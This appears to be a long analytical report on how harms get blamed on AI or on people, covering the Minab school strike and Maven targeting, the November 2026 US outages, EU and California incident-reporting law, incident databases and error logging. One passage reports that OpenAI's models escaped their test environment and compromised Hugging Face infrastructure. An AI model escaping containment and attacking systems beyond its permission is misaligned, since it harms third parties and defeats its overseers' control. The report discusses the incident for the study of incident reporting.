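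The most specific claim comes from a Bloomberg investigation based on accounts from people involved in the Pentagon's internal review. According to EconoTimes's summary, military records still labelled the site as a Revolutionary Guard facility, and Maven then included it among the sites recommended for attack on the first day. This is compatible with Albergotti's account if people put the site on the long list and the software helped move it to the short one. *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* (Klare, 2026) likewise reports senior officials saying that the Pentagon relied on Maven to identify top-priority targets.

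The but-for test gives a clear answer for the label but not for Maven's recommendation. Military experts told Albergotti that a target identified as a school would have come off the list, so a correct label would very probably have prevented the strike. If Maven had recommended nothing, officers might still have chosen the site, since Iran's navy was a leading target and they were attacking the base next door. But they might instead have taken longer and noticed the school. To judge which was more likely, investigators would need to know how Maven ranked the site and what planners would have done without the ranking.

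### Who was supposed to check

Several safeguards could have caught the error. Officers at Central Command are responsible for checking the data that intelligence agencies send them. Albergotti describes a human review in the 24 to 48 hours before a strike, in which anyone who noticed an anomaly could request a software comparison of satellite images over time. An optional procedure also tests the intelligence behind a target. A former senior intelligence official told the Los Angeles Times that skipping it on the first day of a campaign would be unthinkable. The public record doesn't establish whether anyone requested the comparison or carried out the optional procedure.

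There was little time to review targets. Bloomberg's sources said that Maven had reduced work on proposed target lists from hours to minutes. A thousand targets in a day is one every 86 seconds, but we can't infer from this average how long anyone spent on Minab, because many people worked at once and much of the preparation came earlier. Newswav's *Old intelligence and AI?* cites a Washington Post report that officials added hundreds of locations to potential target lists in the weeks before the war, which left more to review.

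There were also fewer people whose job was to look for civilians. Erfan, a partisan commentator who summarizes the Bloomberg investigation in detail, writes that the Pentagon had cut its civilian-harm staff by about 90%, and that Central Command's team had gone from ten people to one. None of these specialists reviewed the site. Blaming only an analyst's mistake or a fault in Maven would leave out these cuts, which political leaders and managers made.

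Some staff at Central Command had expected Maven to flag old or inconsistent intelligence, according to the same account. It did not flag the school. Palantir replied that it "is not responsible for the underlying data nor identifying intelligence deficiencies", and that there was no evidence its software was at fault. If both statements are accurate, officers were relying on a check that Palantir did not believe it was providing. This would resemble automation bias, although the evidence against treating the school as a target was in satellite archives and on the internet, and the officers may not have had it in front of them.

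### An inquiry without published findings

O'Connor reports that the Pentagon had not released its findings by 26 November. CNN was told in July that the findings had reached Central Command in April, and that only a handful of officers could see the interviews with the people involved in the strike. A US official explained the delay by saying that the failures went back years and involved several layers of possible missteps.

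CNN's sources also said that nobody had ordered the usual third stage of damage assessment, in which analysts examine all the relevant imagery and intelligence. The official replied that the independent inquiry replaced that stage, because agencies that might have had a role in the strike should not investigate it. That is a fair reason to keep those agencies from judging fault, but it doesn't justify withholding the lessons from commanders who were still choosing targets.

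Stewart and Ali (2026) report in *Lawmakers demand Pentagon release findings from probe of Iran school strike* that more than two dozen senators asked for an unclassified account in July. Three weeks earlier, President Trump, who had first blamed Iran, was still saying "I don't think it was us". In October, Bloomberg reported that senior officials planned to withhold the findings until after the 3 November midterm elections.

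The report is unpublished, so others have described its conclusions. In Erfan's headline, the Pentagon blames AI, but the Pentagon has not publicly blamed anyone. His article lists old intelligence, staff cuts and over-reliance on AI as three failures that compounded each other.

### Scapegoat or contributor

There is a good case that AI was a scapegoat. The record had been wrong for years, and an intelligence agency had labelled the building a military target before passing the data on. A similar error happened without AI in 1999. According to The New York Times, the CIA used outdated maps and gave the military the wrong site, and an American airstrike killed three people in the Chinese embassy in Belgrade. Planners had assumed that the agency had verified the target. People who blame AI for Minab may overlook the same weakness in the database.

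But "human error" is misleading too if it suggests that bad record-keeping was the only failure. Steven Feldstein, a former State Department official, told O'Connor that operators have very little time to review targets. An officer who believes that software has already screened the list has less reason to open a recent photograph. The phrase also draws attention to analysts rather than the leaders who set the pace and cut the reviewers, much as Elish's idea of the moral crumple zone would predict.

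The retired general David Petraeus said in October that he believed a person had made the final decision. Even if he's right, the more important question is whether that person had the time and information to decide differently, as it is for the physicians who sign UnitedHealth's denials.

The officials who dismissed AI in March and those who described over-reliance in September could both be right, because relying on a system can make people more likely to miss an error that it did not make. There is strong evidence that AI did not create the false label. The claim that reliance on Maven weakened the checking is plausible and fairly specific, but it comes from unnamed officials describing a review that outsiders can't read. Larry Lewis, a former government adviser on reducing civilian harm, told O'Connor that such deaths often came from false assumptions that nobody challenged, and that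 AI that merely copies existing tasks can speed up such errors.

Palantir has since updated Maven so it can re-examine the intelligence behind a target and flag inconsistencies. Erfan treats this as a fix for the gap that contributed to the strike. Like Amazon's safeguards after its December outage, the change is weak evidence of who was at fault. The Yeshiva World's *TARGETING OVERHAUL* (2026) reports that Central Command has also tightened its procedures and expanded its use of AI to verify intelligence. Automated image comparison might well have detected the school. But officers could still miss errors if they stop looking for those the system doesn't flag, as Skitka's students did when their aid gave no alert.

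### Two database entries

Public databases of AI incidents recorded the strike while its cause was still in dispute. The OECD's *AI Targeting Error Leads to Civilian Deaths in Iran* comes from a monitor that collects and classifies news automatically. The machine-written summary in its 19 March 2026 version states that a US military AI system, "reportedly Claude", caused a targeting error that killed 165 to 180 civilians. Eight days earlier, The New York Times had reported that officials considered AI an unlikely cause.

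The entry also contradicts itself by listing death as the type of harm while classing the event as an "AI hazard" and explaining that no direct harm has occurred. The software seems to have taken the summary from one story and the label from another. The six articles grouped under the entry are all in Italian, and most concern Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon or other military uses of AI. The explanation for the hazard label is word for word the one attached to an article about Anthropic's court case. Only one of the six, on "red lines" for AI, is classified as an incident with deaths. A notice on the page says that the information does not represent the OECD's official views.

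The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1492*, which names a human editor, is more carefully worded. Its title describes a "purportedly" AI-enabled system that was "reportedly" implicated. The description mentions possible reliance on outdated data, and says the campaign's targeting used Maven without claiming that Maven chose the school.

Further down the page, however, a machine-made classification lists "AI" as the main cause and files the event under "lack of capability or robustness". The cause field is supposed to record which entity is *presented* as the main cause. Yet one of the entry's two news reports is a Guardian article headlined "AI got the blame for the Iran school bombing", and according to it the truth is more worrying. A researcher who sorted the database by cause would count Minab as an AI failure, even though the entry's description presents the cause as uncertain.

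In August, the entry still listed only those two reports and mentioned neither the analyst's 2019 note nor the warnings that CNN reported in July. Either database may have revised its entry since these versions.

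## The November 2026 outages in the United States

Between 12 and 17 November 2026, a series of computer failures in the United States cut off email, grounded flights, held up bank payments and took down an internal network at the National Security Agency (NSA), the country's electronic intelligence agency. As after the Minab strike, some people blamed AI before anyone had published a cause. Unlike Amazon's agent, the AI in this case may never have touched the systems that failed. Officials and security experts soon said instead that AI had found flaws in software and that people had broken the systems while hurrying to fix those flaws.

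### What failed

The dates of the main failures come from *The Trump White House is starting to admit AI is breaking the internet* (Lichtenberg, 2026) and *Classified communications network at the National Security Agency goes down* (Tucker and Toropin, 2026).

| Date | Failure | Cause given by those running the system |
|---|---|---|
| 12 November | Microsoft's email and other office services, for nearly 24 hours | A hidden defect in Windows, described in a final report |
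| 13 November | Radar and radio links at 17 of 22 regional air traffic centres, which halted departures nationwide | A badly installed router, with some details in dispute |
| 16 November | Online banking and payments at JPMorgan Chase, for hours | A software bug |
| 17 November | NSANet, which NSA staff use for classified information | "Routine maintenance" |
| 17 November | Apple's App Store and Apple Music | An internal update |

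United Airlines also lost several applications its pilots use, but only for 30 minutes, according to *Recent spate of outages attributed to technical issues* (Deutscher, 2026).

It isn't clear how many banks had outages of their own. Forlini (2026), in *'A failure of implementation'*, lists separate outages at Bank of America, Wells Fargo and JPMorgan Chase. But Lichtenberg describes customers of other banks reporting delays on transactions that involved Chase, and Dina (2026), in *Chase blames a software bug for Monday’s US online banking outages*, says the trouble spread to Zelle, a payment service that many banks share. The outages may therefore have been largely one failure at Chase that customers of other banks also noticed.

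### From superintelligence to rushed patches

On the evening of 16 November, Homeland Security Secretary Markwayne Mullin told Fox News, "I believe that it's the SI." SI, or superintelligence, is the Trump administration's preferred term for AI. Lichtenberg reports that Mullin was repeating the theory of a technology industry contact, whom he would not name. The contact suspected that AI software able to write code and repair itself might directly overwhelm other systems by working too fast for them.

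Mullin gave no evidence for it, and in the same interview he called the incidents "all individually unrelated", which is hard to reconcile with a single cause. The AI critic Gary Marcus told Lichtenberg that he shared the contact's intuition and doubted that the companies were being fully candid. He may be right about their candour, but that would not show that an AI was at fault, since a company can hide an ordinary mistake just as easily.

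The next day, Mullin told reporters that "new technology" was going "on top of really old computer systems" and overwhelming them (Tangermann, 2026, *Banks and the NSA Admit That Yes, It Was AI*). His explanation could also describe technology other than AI, such as a new router on an old network.

Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, gave a similar explanation that day. He said that many organisations were patching old systems (changing software to close security holes) and that "things like this" happen when they do. Clayton does not mention AI in the remarks that Tucker and Toropin quote. But Senator Mark Warner, the Democratic vice chairman of the Senate Intelligence Committee, said that AI was finding vulnerabilities so quickly that companies and agencies felt pressure to patch them immediately, "often all at once".

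By 18 November, the Washington Sun had reported that Wall Street executives and the NSA had privately told members of Congress much the same thing. Stanciuc (2026) says in *Banks and the NSA blame US outages on rushed fixes* that the newspaper relied on three unnamed people familiar with the talks, and that her own publication had not verified the story.

Not everyone who has repeated this account can vouch for it. A spokesperson for Warner's team told Forlini that botched patches were linked to the NSA and banking outages, but this may not be independent confirmation. Warner's committee oversees the NSA, so his staff may have heard this in the same private talks. The explanation also suits the banks, because it presents a failure as a result of protecting customers. The account could still be true, and the banks and the NSA know far more about their own systems than Mullin's contact did.

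News reports often shortened the claim to "AI-driven patches", which can mean patches that an AI wrote or patches that people wrote because AI had found a flaw. If an AI wrote a faulty patch, it made the error, but if it only found the flaw, someone else made the error or nobody did. The fuller accounts from Stanciuc and Forlini describe AI as finding the flaws.

### How AI can cause an outage without touching the system

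The rushed-patch account has four steps, and the evidence is much better for the early ones.

| Step | Evidence | Possible fix |
|---|---|---|
| AI finds many flaws | Anthropic said its Claude Mythos model had found over 10,000 | Slow or stagger the search |
| Urgency rises because attackers have similar AI | Bank of America hired 1,000 contractors to patch flaws that Mythos had exposed, on top of 3,000 staff | Rank flaws, so that only dangerous ones get emergency treatment |
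| People install many patches at once | Microsoft's monthly update fixed about 1,400 flaws in October, compared with about 170 a year earlier | Test more, and try patches on a few machines first |
| A patch breaks something, or the changes overload the system | Unnamed sources and Warner's spokesperson, for the banks and the NSA | Monitor systems closely, make changes easy to undo and replace old equipment |

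The figures for Mythos come from Tangermann, those for Bank of America from Forlini, and those for Microsoft's updates from Stanciuc.

More patches would cause more outages even if everyone worked as carefully as before. If each fix independently has a probability *p* of breaking something important, the chance of at least one breakage among *n* fixes is

1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ.

Suppose that *p* is 1 in 2,000, an invented figure. The chance of at least one breakage is then about 8% with 170 fixes and about 50% with 1,400. If haste also doubles the risk of each fix, the chance rises to about 75%. Real fixes are not independent, and Microsoft bundles many into one update, so these numbers are not a forecast of anyone's outages, but they show the effect of volume separately from that of carelessness. In this example, a company that restored its old standard of testing would still have about a 50% chance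 of a breakage. To return to 8%, it would have to cut the risk of each fix to about an eighth of its old level.

Both AI and people can count as causes of an outage under the but-for test here. An organisation might have had no reason to install so many patches that week without AI's discoveries, and it might have caught the bad one if it had tested more. But unlike the clerk and the AI in the spending report, AI and people would have contributed in different ways. People would have made the change that broke the system, while AI would have affected the pressure they worked under.

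Someone who blames AI will probably want to restrict the search for flaws. Stanciuc mentions a new House bill that cites the speed of AI bug-hunting. Slowing the search would reduce the rush, but the flaws would remain, and attackers with similar tools could find them. Blaming people leads to training, testing and approval rules. These would help with a careless engineer, but much less with one who has eight times as many fixes to check and no extra time.

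Forlini's experts disagree about whether anyone failed. Amit Shah, who runs an AI company, calls what happened "a failure of implementation". He says an AI can find a vulnerability in seconds without knowing what else fixing it will break, and the person approving the patch sees a recommendation rather than the systems the patch affects. His diagnosis suggests that this person needs better information, and that telling him to be more careful would not be enough.

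Cliff Steinhauer of the National Cybersecurity Alliance agrees that staff don't always have time to test updates fully, but he sees the disruption as a phase organisations have to go through. He compares it to closing a cracked bridge for repairs, which is better than letting it collapse. If a bank knowingly accepts a small risk of an outage to fix a dangerous security flaw, and then has the outage, it may have made no error. To decide, an investigator would need to know how dangerous the flaw was and whether the bank could safely have waited another week. Forlini also asks whether the AI tools overstated the danger. If they did, part of the error would be the AI's.

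### Two headlines from one report

Tangermann and Stanciuc both published articles about the Washington Sun's report on 18 November. Tangermann's headline ends with "Yes, It Was AI That Caused the Massive Outages", while Stanciuc's gives the cause as "rushed fixes for AI-found flaws". Someone who saw only Tangermann's headline could reasonably conclude that AI had attacked or damaged the systems, whereas a reader of Stanciuc's would think of overworked engineers.

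The articles give almost the same account, but their headlines differ. Tangermann explains that organisations inadvertently overwhelmed their own systems with updates meant to protect them from AI-assisted hackers. His headline names the first step in this sequence of causes, while Stanciuc's names a later step and the reason for it. Hers is the better description because a reader can infer the rest of the sequence from it.

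The word "Admit" in Tangermann's headline is also a problem, because neither the banks nor the NSA had publicly admitted anything, and the NSA mentioned only scheduled maintenance in its statement. Stanciuc's headline on The Next Web's page includes "reportedly", but the version prepared for social media leaves it out.

Fortune changed its emphasis within about a day. Lichtenberg's article, based on Mullin's interview, had a headline describing bank accounts and airline tickets as "under attack from rogue AI". But in the article, Mullin is 98% certain there was no cyberattack, and Lichtenberg observes that Mullin's description sounds more like the companies' ordinary explanations than like a rogue superintelligence. Forlini's headline the next afternoon gave AI "a key role in some outages", with a warning that it was not the role readers might expect. The word "some" matters because banks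 and the NSA can't speak for Microsoft or air traffic control.

By contrast, Crosscheck's *Did Bank CEOs and the NSA Tell Congress AI Patches Caused the Outages?* (2026), a fact-check from a little-known website, rated the claim about AI-driven patches misleading because, it said, official explanations from the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), JPMorgan and the NSA contradicted it. The JPMorgan and NSA explanations do not clearly contradict the claim. Chase blamed a software bug, and an FBI official traced the outage to software that the bank had released earlier that Monday, according to Lichtenberg. A faulty security patch would fit both statements. The NSA's "routine maintenance" could also include patching, though "scheduled" and "routine" do not fit rushed work well. Crosscheck had better grounds for rating two broader claims unproven, including the claim that AI-accelerated patching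 had caused the whole wave of outages.

### Findings since 18 November

The two failures with the most detailed explanations did not fit the rushed-patch account well. In its final report of 20 November, Microsoft (2026) blamed a *latent* defect in Windows, meaning one that had not yet caused trouble. The defect surfaced when planned maintenance had reduced capacity, traffic from the messaging service Teams had shifted to the servers that handle email, and North American use was at its peak. The overloaded servers then stopped responding.

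Microsoft treats the defect as the cause and the three conditions as triggers, because its systems would normally have handled all three. The conditions may also have been causes under the but-for test, which asks whether the outage would have happened without them. Planned maintenance can include security patching, so AI bug-hunting could have contributed indirectly, but this is speculation. Lichtenberg reports that the defect dated from July and that Microsoft said the outage was not related to AI agents.

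The explanation for the air traffic failure is clearer now than it was in mid-November, and it does not involve AI. FAA Administrator Bryan Bedford told Congress on 1 December that technicians had tried and failed to install a router in El Dorado, Arkansas, on 21 October, and had tried again on 13 November. MPR News' *FAA leader says ground stop caused by bad installation of new router* (2026) reports that a flaw in the fibre-optic line made the router hard to configure, but a technician, in Bedford's words, "forced it through". The router then flooded the network with messages, which destabilised radar and communications across the country.

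The people and companies involved still describe the cause differently. In a statement of 30 November, the contractor L3Harris blamed an incompatibility between two types of router, made worse by a switch from copper wire to fibre. The router's maker had said earlier that the device "functioned as it was configured by the installer" (Hanson, 2026, *New ground stop details emerge ahead of Duffy, FAA chief grilling*). On 2 December, Transportation Secretary Sean Duffy told senators that a configuration error and poor network monitoring had both contributed (Airways Magazine, *Duffy Points to Arkansas Router Error in FAA Ground Stop*).

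These explanations are mostly compatible, but each makes someone different responsible for the repair. L3Harris has asked the router's maker to change its software. By the maker's account, the repair falls to the installer, and by Duffy's, both L3Harris and the FAA need to improve their monitoring. So people argue just as much over which cause to name when every candidate is a person, a company or an ordinary machine.

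AI is unlikely to have had even a remote role here. L3Harris was replacing old copper lines under a programme that had already reached thousands of sites over the years, so the router was not a hasty response to newly found flaws. Hanson also describes a 2009 FAA outage that delayed 820 flights after a technician at Harris, a predecessor of L3Harris, misconfigured a router. Mullin's second explanation, new technology on old systems, fits this failure far better than his first. Duffy also has a reason to favour it, since after the ground stop he nearly doubled his request for FAA funding, to $50 billion.

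Part of the explanation for the air traffic outage is still provisional. Duffy was describing what investigators had found so far, and Hanson noted on 1 December that the FAA still publicly listed the root cause as under investigation. A second router, in Texas, had also malfunctioned, and L3Harris's statement did not explain that router's role.

The link to AI is most plausible for Chase and the NSA, but it remains unconfirmed. Their explanations, a "software bug" at Chase and "routine maintenance" at the NSA, do not establish whether either organisation was installing a patch for a flaw that AI had found. Even if one of them was, the patch might have failed for reasons unrelated to haste. Records of what each organisation changed, why, and how long it tested the change would answer most of these questions.

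## How incident reports record causes, and what wrong records do to oversight

Laws on reporting AI incidents could give regulators such records. But in Europe, a company first has to decide whether its AI helped cause a harm to know whether it must report it. If the company wrongly blames a user, the regulator may never hear of the event.

Laws that require incident reports for general-purpose AI are recent. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025) found that by July 2025 only China and the European Union had them. California passed its own, SB 53, later that year.

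### The European test of cause

The EU's AI Act requires a report when a high-risk AI system, such as one that screens job applicants or scores borrowers, causes a *serious incident*. The Act defines this as an incident or malfunction that "directly or indirectly leads to" death or serious damage to someone's health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of laws protecting fundamental rights, or serious harm to property or the environment.

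Article 73 of the EU AI Act makes the provider, usually the company that developed the system or sells it under its own name, responsible for reporting an incident. The report is due as soon as the provider establishes a causal link between the system and the incident, or a reasonable likelihood of one, and no later than 15 days after it learns of the incident. The limit is 10 days for a death and 2 days for a disruption of critical infrastructure. The provider then investigates its own system, and must tell the authorities before changing it in a way that could affect later study of the causes.

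The European Commission's *Draft Guidance Article 73 AI Act* (2025) adopts the but-for test, under which a malfunction counts as a cause if the same harm would not, or probably would not, have happened without it. In one of the Commission's examples, an AI wrongly classes a patient as low-risk, and a doctor then overlooks a condition that would otherwise have been easy to find. The AI still counts as a cause, even though the doctor missed its error. That seems right, and the example is close to what happened in the nursing study.

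The guidance then narrows the test by excluding incidents due to "unexpected errors by the system-users", without specifying which errors a provider should expect. In the experiments, people followed wrong machine advice so often that a provider could hardly call it unexpected. But the provider makes that judgement first, and it has much the same reason as Amazon to blame the user.

The EU's rules for medical devices handle this better because they count both "use-error due to ergonomic features" and inadequate information from the manufacturer as incidents. The ambiguous "total" that misled the clerk was an error of this kind. A device maker would have to treat it as an incident, while an AI provider could read the draft guidance as excluding it. Cases like the Commission's example of the low-risk patient may often fall under the medical rules anyway, because the provider of an AI system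 that is itself a medical device has to report only breaches of fundamental rights under Article 73.

### What is in force in December 2026

Article 73 has applied since 2 August 2026, but it has little practical effect yet. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), an EU amending law published in July, postponed the parts of the Act that define high-risk systems and set most of the duties for them. Those parts will apply from 2 December 2027 to stand-alone systems such as hiring software, and from 2 August 2028 to AI built into regulated products such as toys. The amendment does not list Article 73 among the postponed provisions, so on the plainest reading, the duty to report already exists, but the rules that determine which systems it covers do not yet apply.

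The postponed parts also include the duty of *deployers*, the organisations that use a system, to tell the provider about an incident. Without their reports, a provider may not learn that anything went wrong. A high-risk system on the market before the new dates will generally stay outside the Act until someone significantly changes its design, but systems meant for public authorities must comply by August 2030.

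The EU has separate rules for the most capable general-purpose models. Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines, Introduces New Rules* explains that these rules have applied since August 2025, and that the EU's AI Office has been able to enforce them since August 2026. Providers of models with *systemic risk* must report serious incidents to that office. According to act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*, the Commission has made clear that a report is not an admission of wrongdoing, which should make companies a little less reluctant to name their own AI as a cause.

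An incident in July 2026 exposed a gap in these rules. During an internal test, OpenAI's models escaped their environment and compromised part of the infrastructure of Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models. Hugging Face announced on 16 July that an autonomous AI agent had attacked it. Five days later, OpenAI disclosed that its own models were responsible (Arnold and Llerena, 2026, *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*).

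OpenAI also informed the AI Office. Bastians and Herbosch (2026), in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting—If We’re Lucky*, conclude that this incident was reportable but that future ones may not be. One difficulty, according to TNW's *OpenAI has filed an EU incident report on the hijacked German wiki*, is that the reporting duty begins when a company puts a model on the market, and OpenAI said it had never released the model chiefly responsible for the breach.

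OpenAI reported the wiki incident although nobody had stolen anything or demonstrated measurable harm. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI gives companies five days to report a cybersecurity breach and 15 to report serious harm, but it sets no obvious deadline for reporting a model that merely behaves in ways nobody intended.

California's SB 53, in force since 1 January 2026, covers only developers of the most powerful AI models. They must report a critical safety incident to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days. Fisher Phillips' *California Lawmakers Pass Landmark AI Transparency Law for Frontier Models* gives loss of control and malicious misuse as examples of such incidents. The limit is 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury, according to the security company ObjectSecurity. An analysis of the bill for the California Legislature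 describes the catastrophic risks that SB 53 addresses as those that would cause more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage.

In California, too, the developer gives the first account of what its model did. The Office of Emergency Services reports to the Governor and the Legislature, but the law, as published on Counsel Stack, requires it to leave out anything that would compromise a developer's trade secrets or cybersecurity. Outsiders may therefore learn that an incident happened without being able to check its cause.

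Most errors in shared work would trigger neither law. Amazon's December outage, which took down a cost-reporting tool for 13 hours, would hardly count as an irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure even if it had happened in Europe. Evidence about everyday errors therefore has to come from companies' private logs or from public databases.

### Databases built from the news

The two best-known public databases both rely on press reports, but they process them differently.

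| | AI Incident Database | OECD monitor |
|---|---|---|
| How an event gets in | Someone submits a published report, and editors review it | Software collects stories from news outlets |
| Who describes it | A named editor | Software |
| How it records the cause | In some entries, software records which entity the reports present as the main cause | Software judges whether an AI system directly or indirectly led to harm |
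| What happens to similar events | Editors can list them as variants of the first one | The monitor groups related articles under one entry |

The OECD's monitor sorts articles into incidents (AI has led to harm), hazards (it plausibly could) and background information. Its definition of an incident uses the same words as the AI Act, "directly or indirectly", but the monitor applies them to news stories, not to a system's records, so its software can check only whether an article describes AI as having led to harm. If a journalist gets the cause wrong, the database records the wrong cause too, as happened with at least one of the Minab entries.

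Human editors can help with this by writing "reportedly" or waiting for a second source, but editing doesn't help with events that never reach the news. When a company records an AI's mistake as an employee's, journalists have no AI story to write, whereas an early rumour about AI can lead to dozens of articles before anyone investigates. Press-based databases therefore probably miss many AI errors that companies blame on people and include some human errors that journalists blame on AI.

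Counts of the entries can also be misleading. The AI Incident Database lists an event as a *variant* of an earlier one if both have the same causes, harms and AI system. This prevents one recurring fault from dominating the list, but a fault that recurred 500 times could count as a single incident. An editor also has to know the cause of an event to decide whether it is a variant.

Neither database records how often people make similar errors without AI, or how often an AI does the same task correctly. Both are useful for finding examples of what can go wrong, but nobody can calculate an error rate from them.

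### How wrong attributions change the totals

A company's own log could in principle supply that rate, but only if reviewers find the errors and attribute them correctly. The number of errors that the log attributes to AI is

recorded AI errors = (AI errors × share found × share of those correctly logged) + (human errors × share found × share of those logged as AI).

Suppose a finance department's reports contain 60 AI errors and 40 human errors in a year. Reviewers find 50% of the AI errors and 75% of the human errors, or 30 of each. Of the errors they find, they log 20% of the AI errors as human and 10% of the human errors as AI.

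| Who made the error | Errors made | Errors found | Logged as AI | Logged as human |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI | 60 | 30 | 24 | 6 |
| A person | 40 | 30 | 3 | 27 |
| Total | 100 | 60 | 27 | 33 |

The AI made 60% of the errors, but the log attributes only 27 of its 60 recorded errors (45%) to the AI. Most of the difference comes from errors that nobody found. Even if reviewers had attributed every recorded error correctly, the AI's share in the log would have been only 50%. Misattribution accounts for the other five percentage points.

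Misattribution can also inflate the AI's share of errors. If reviewers log 40% of human errors as AI errors but attribute every AI error correctly, the log shows 42 AI errors (30 + 12) and 18 human ones, so the AI's apparent share is 70%.

A log can give the right share of AI errors for the wrong reasons. If reviewers log 20% of the human errors as AI errors and never log an AI error as human, they record 36 AI errors out of 60. That is the correct share, 60%, but only because the six human errors blamed on the AI offset the larger number of AI errors that reviewers missed. A manager who checks the share against an outside estimate would find nothing wrong, although one in six of the entries that name the AI would be false.

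These rates are invented, and the experiments on teachers and code reviewers don't show what realistic rates would be. In some departments, reviewers may find AI errors more easily than human ones. The formula also assigns each error to one maker, so a department would have to count handover errors separately.

### What managers do with a wrong log

A manager who sees the 45% figure may decide that the AI is the more reliable of the two and let it send out reports without review. Reviewers had been correcting 30 of its errors before the reports left the department. Without review, the number of AI errors that reach other people doubles from 30 to 60, even though the AI makes no more errors than before.

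The 70% figure could lead her to withdraw a useful tool. The AI's share of the errors doesn't show whether it is less accurate than people, because the share also depends on how much work each did. Suppose the AI made its 60 errors in 6,000 figures, while people made their 40 in 1,000. The AI's error rate is 1%, and theirs is 4%. If people took over the AI's work at the same error rate, they would make 240 errors instead of 60. This comparison could be unfair to people, since the AI's figures might be easier than the ones they handle.

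Misattribution also leads to the wrong fixes. In six of the 33 errors logged as human, the AI had misread a ledger. The department might therefore send six clerks on a course in reading ledgers instead of fixing the software.

A biased log can make itself worse. Of the 40 errors that reviewers missed, 30 were the AI's, so extra checking would probably help most on the AI's work. But a manager who trusts the log will move reviewers toward the clerks' work. Suppose reviewers then find 40% of the AI's errors and 80% of the clerks', and misattribute errors as often as before. The log now attributes about 22 of 56 errors, or 40%, to the AI. The AI appears to have improved, which seems to justify checking it even less.

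If the department also had to report its AI errors to a regulator, it would send the 27 it had logged as the AI's. The regulator would learn of 24 of the AI's 60 errors, and would be told that three human errors were the AI's.

### A survey without a common test of cause

Stokel-Walker (2026) reports a poll of 300 senior engineering leaders at large American and British companies, in which 81% said that in the previous six months their organisation had experienced an incident or outage "linked to" its use of AI coding tools. The article's headline, *AI code causes real world production outages*, presents that link as a cause.

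Respondents had no common test for whether an outage was linked to AI. One may have counted only outages that began with a faulty line of AI-written code, while another may have counted any outage in a system built with AI's help, which now means most outages at many companies. To apply the but-for test, an engineer would have to ask whether the outage would still have happened if a person had written the code, and few companies investigate that.

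The 81% is also a share of companies, not of outages. Suppose each company had 20 incidents in six months, and each incident had an 8% chance of a link to AI. The chance of at least one linked incident would then be

1 − 0.92²⁰ ≈ 81%,

although 92% of the incidents had no link to AI at all. A company with more incidents would need an even smaller share. The survey is decent evidence that engineering leaders often connect AI tools with trouble, but it can't show how much of the trouble AI causes.

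In another of its findings, 93% of the leaders said an AI hallucination had led someone to misdiagnose the root cause of a problem. This too could have happened only once at each company. Still, if engineers use AI to investigate failures, its mistakes can enter the log as findings about what went wrong, and those mistakes won't necessarily favour the AI.

The poll comes from Undo, which sells debugging software and so benefits if companies worry about bugs. New Relic, which published *The 2026 State of AI Coding Report* (2026), sells tools for monitoring software. The report's summary has the heading "78% more incidents", but according to the text below it, 78% of respondents *report* more incidents once AI-generated code ships. That would be true even if each of them had seen only a 5% increase, in which case the heading would be badly wrong.

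### Whether to ask who erred

Many safety researchers would say that counting AI and human errors more accurately addresses the wrong question. Sidney Dekker argues in *The Field Guide to Understanding Human Error* that human error is usually a symptom of deeper trouble in the system. People mostly do what makes sense to them given their goals, their knowledge and where their attention is, so an investigator should work out why an action looked reasonable at the time. Recording "human error" as the cause tends to end the inquiry before anyone finds that more useful explanation.

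Software companies have adopted a related practice, the *blameless review*. After a failure, the staff involved write down what happened and list the contributing factors, on the understanding that nobody will punish them. The practical argument is that people who expect punishment hide what they did, and the company then can't fix the problem.

This approach would have helped after the November outages. Commentators argued over whether AI or people had caused them, when a more useful question was why engineers had to install so many patches at once. Blameless reviews protect staff, but they don't remove a company's interest in protecting its products. Someone at Amazon still deleted the line about AI from a list of contributing factors, for whatever reason.

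But a manager can't decide how much an AI may do alone without knowing how often it makes mistakes. A hospital that wants to leave scans unread when an AI calls them normal needs to know how many of those scans are abnormal. It can't get that number from sympathetic accounts of why each failure made sense. Recording that the AI made an error needn't frighten anyone, since log entries can use "a clerk" or "the AI" instead of names. The people who built or bought the AI may feel accused, but the log needn't name them either.

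Dekker's approach raises a more serious problem for this reply, because an AI's error rate may not depend on the AI alone. Suppose an AI misreads 1% of typed invoices and 8% of handwritten ones. If a tenth of the invoices are handwritten, its overall error rate is 1.7%. If a new supplier raises that share to half, the error rate rises to 4.5% without any change to the AI. A manager who relied on the earlier figure would expect too few errors, even though it was accurate for the earlier mix of invoices. Recording the conditions along with each error would address this, but it makes the log slower to fill in.

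Counting errors also works only where someone can recognise an error without knowing the outcome. A ledger shows whether £540,000 is correct, but an engineer's decision to approve a patch on a busy afternoon has no such reference, and reviewers will be tempted to call it an error only if the patch fails. A blameless account is probably more informative than an error rate for decisions of that kind, while a department needs both for figures, labels and measurements.

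### Keeping better records

The easiest improvement is to replace the single "cause" box with separate fields for who made the error and who missed it. If an AI writes the wrong travel figure and a manager approves it, the form can then record that the AI made the error and the manager missed it. Both fields should accept several names, and "unknown".

In the worked example, reviewers logged six AI errors as human. If they logged four of them that way because a person had approved the AI's work, separate fields would correct those four. The log would then attribute 31 of 60 errors to the AI, or about 52%. Adding one question would improve the log, but the AI's share would still be below 60% because no form can include errors that nobody found.

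A third field should give the evidence for each attribution, so that readers can tell whether it is based on a comparison of saved drafts or on a guess. Forms should also make it easy to change an attribution later. The European Commission's *Incident Report for Serious Incidents under the AI Act* (2025), a draft form for high-risk systems, distinguishes initial, follow-up and final reports. The distinction matters because a provider may have only a suspicion when the first deadline arrives.

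#### Planting errors

A department can estimate how many errors reviewers miss by putting known mistakes into AI-written and human-written work and counting how many the reviewers find. It removes the rest before the work goes out. Airports test their staff in a similar way, by inserting images of weapons into X-ray scans of real bags.

The result lets the department correct its log. Once it has sorted out the misattributions, it has 30 AI errors and 30 human ones. If reviewers found half of the planted AI errors and three quarters of the planted human ones, the estimated totals are

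30 ÷ 0.50 = 60 AI errors and 30 ÷ 0.75 = 40 human errors.

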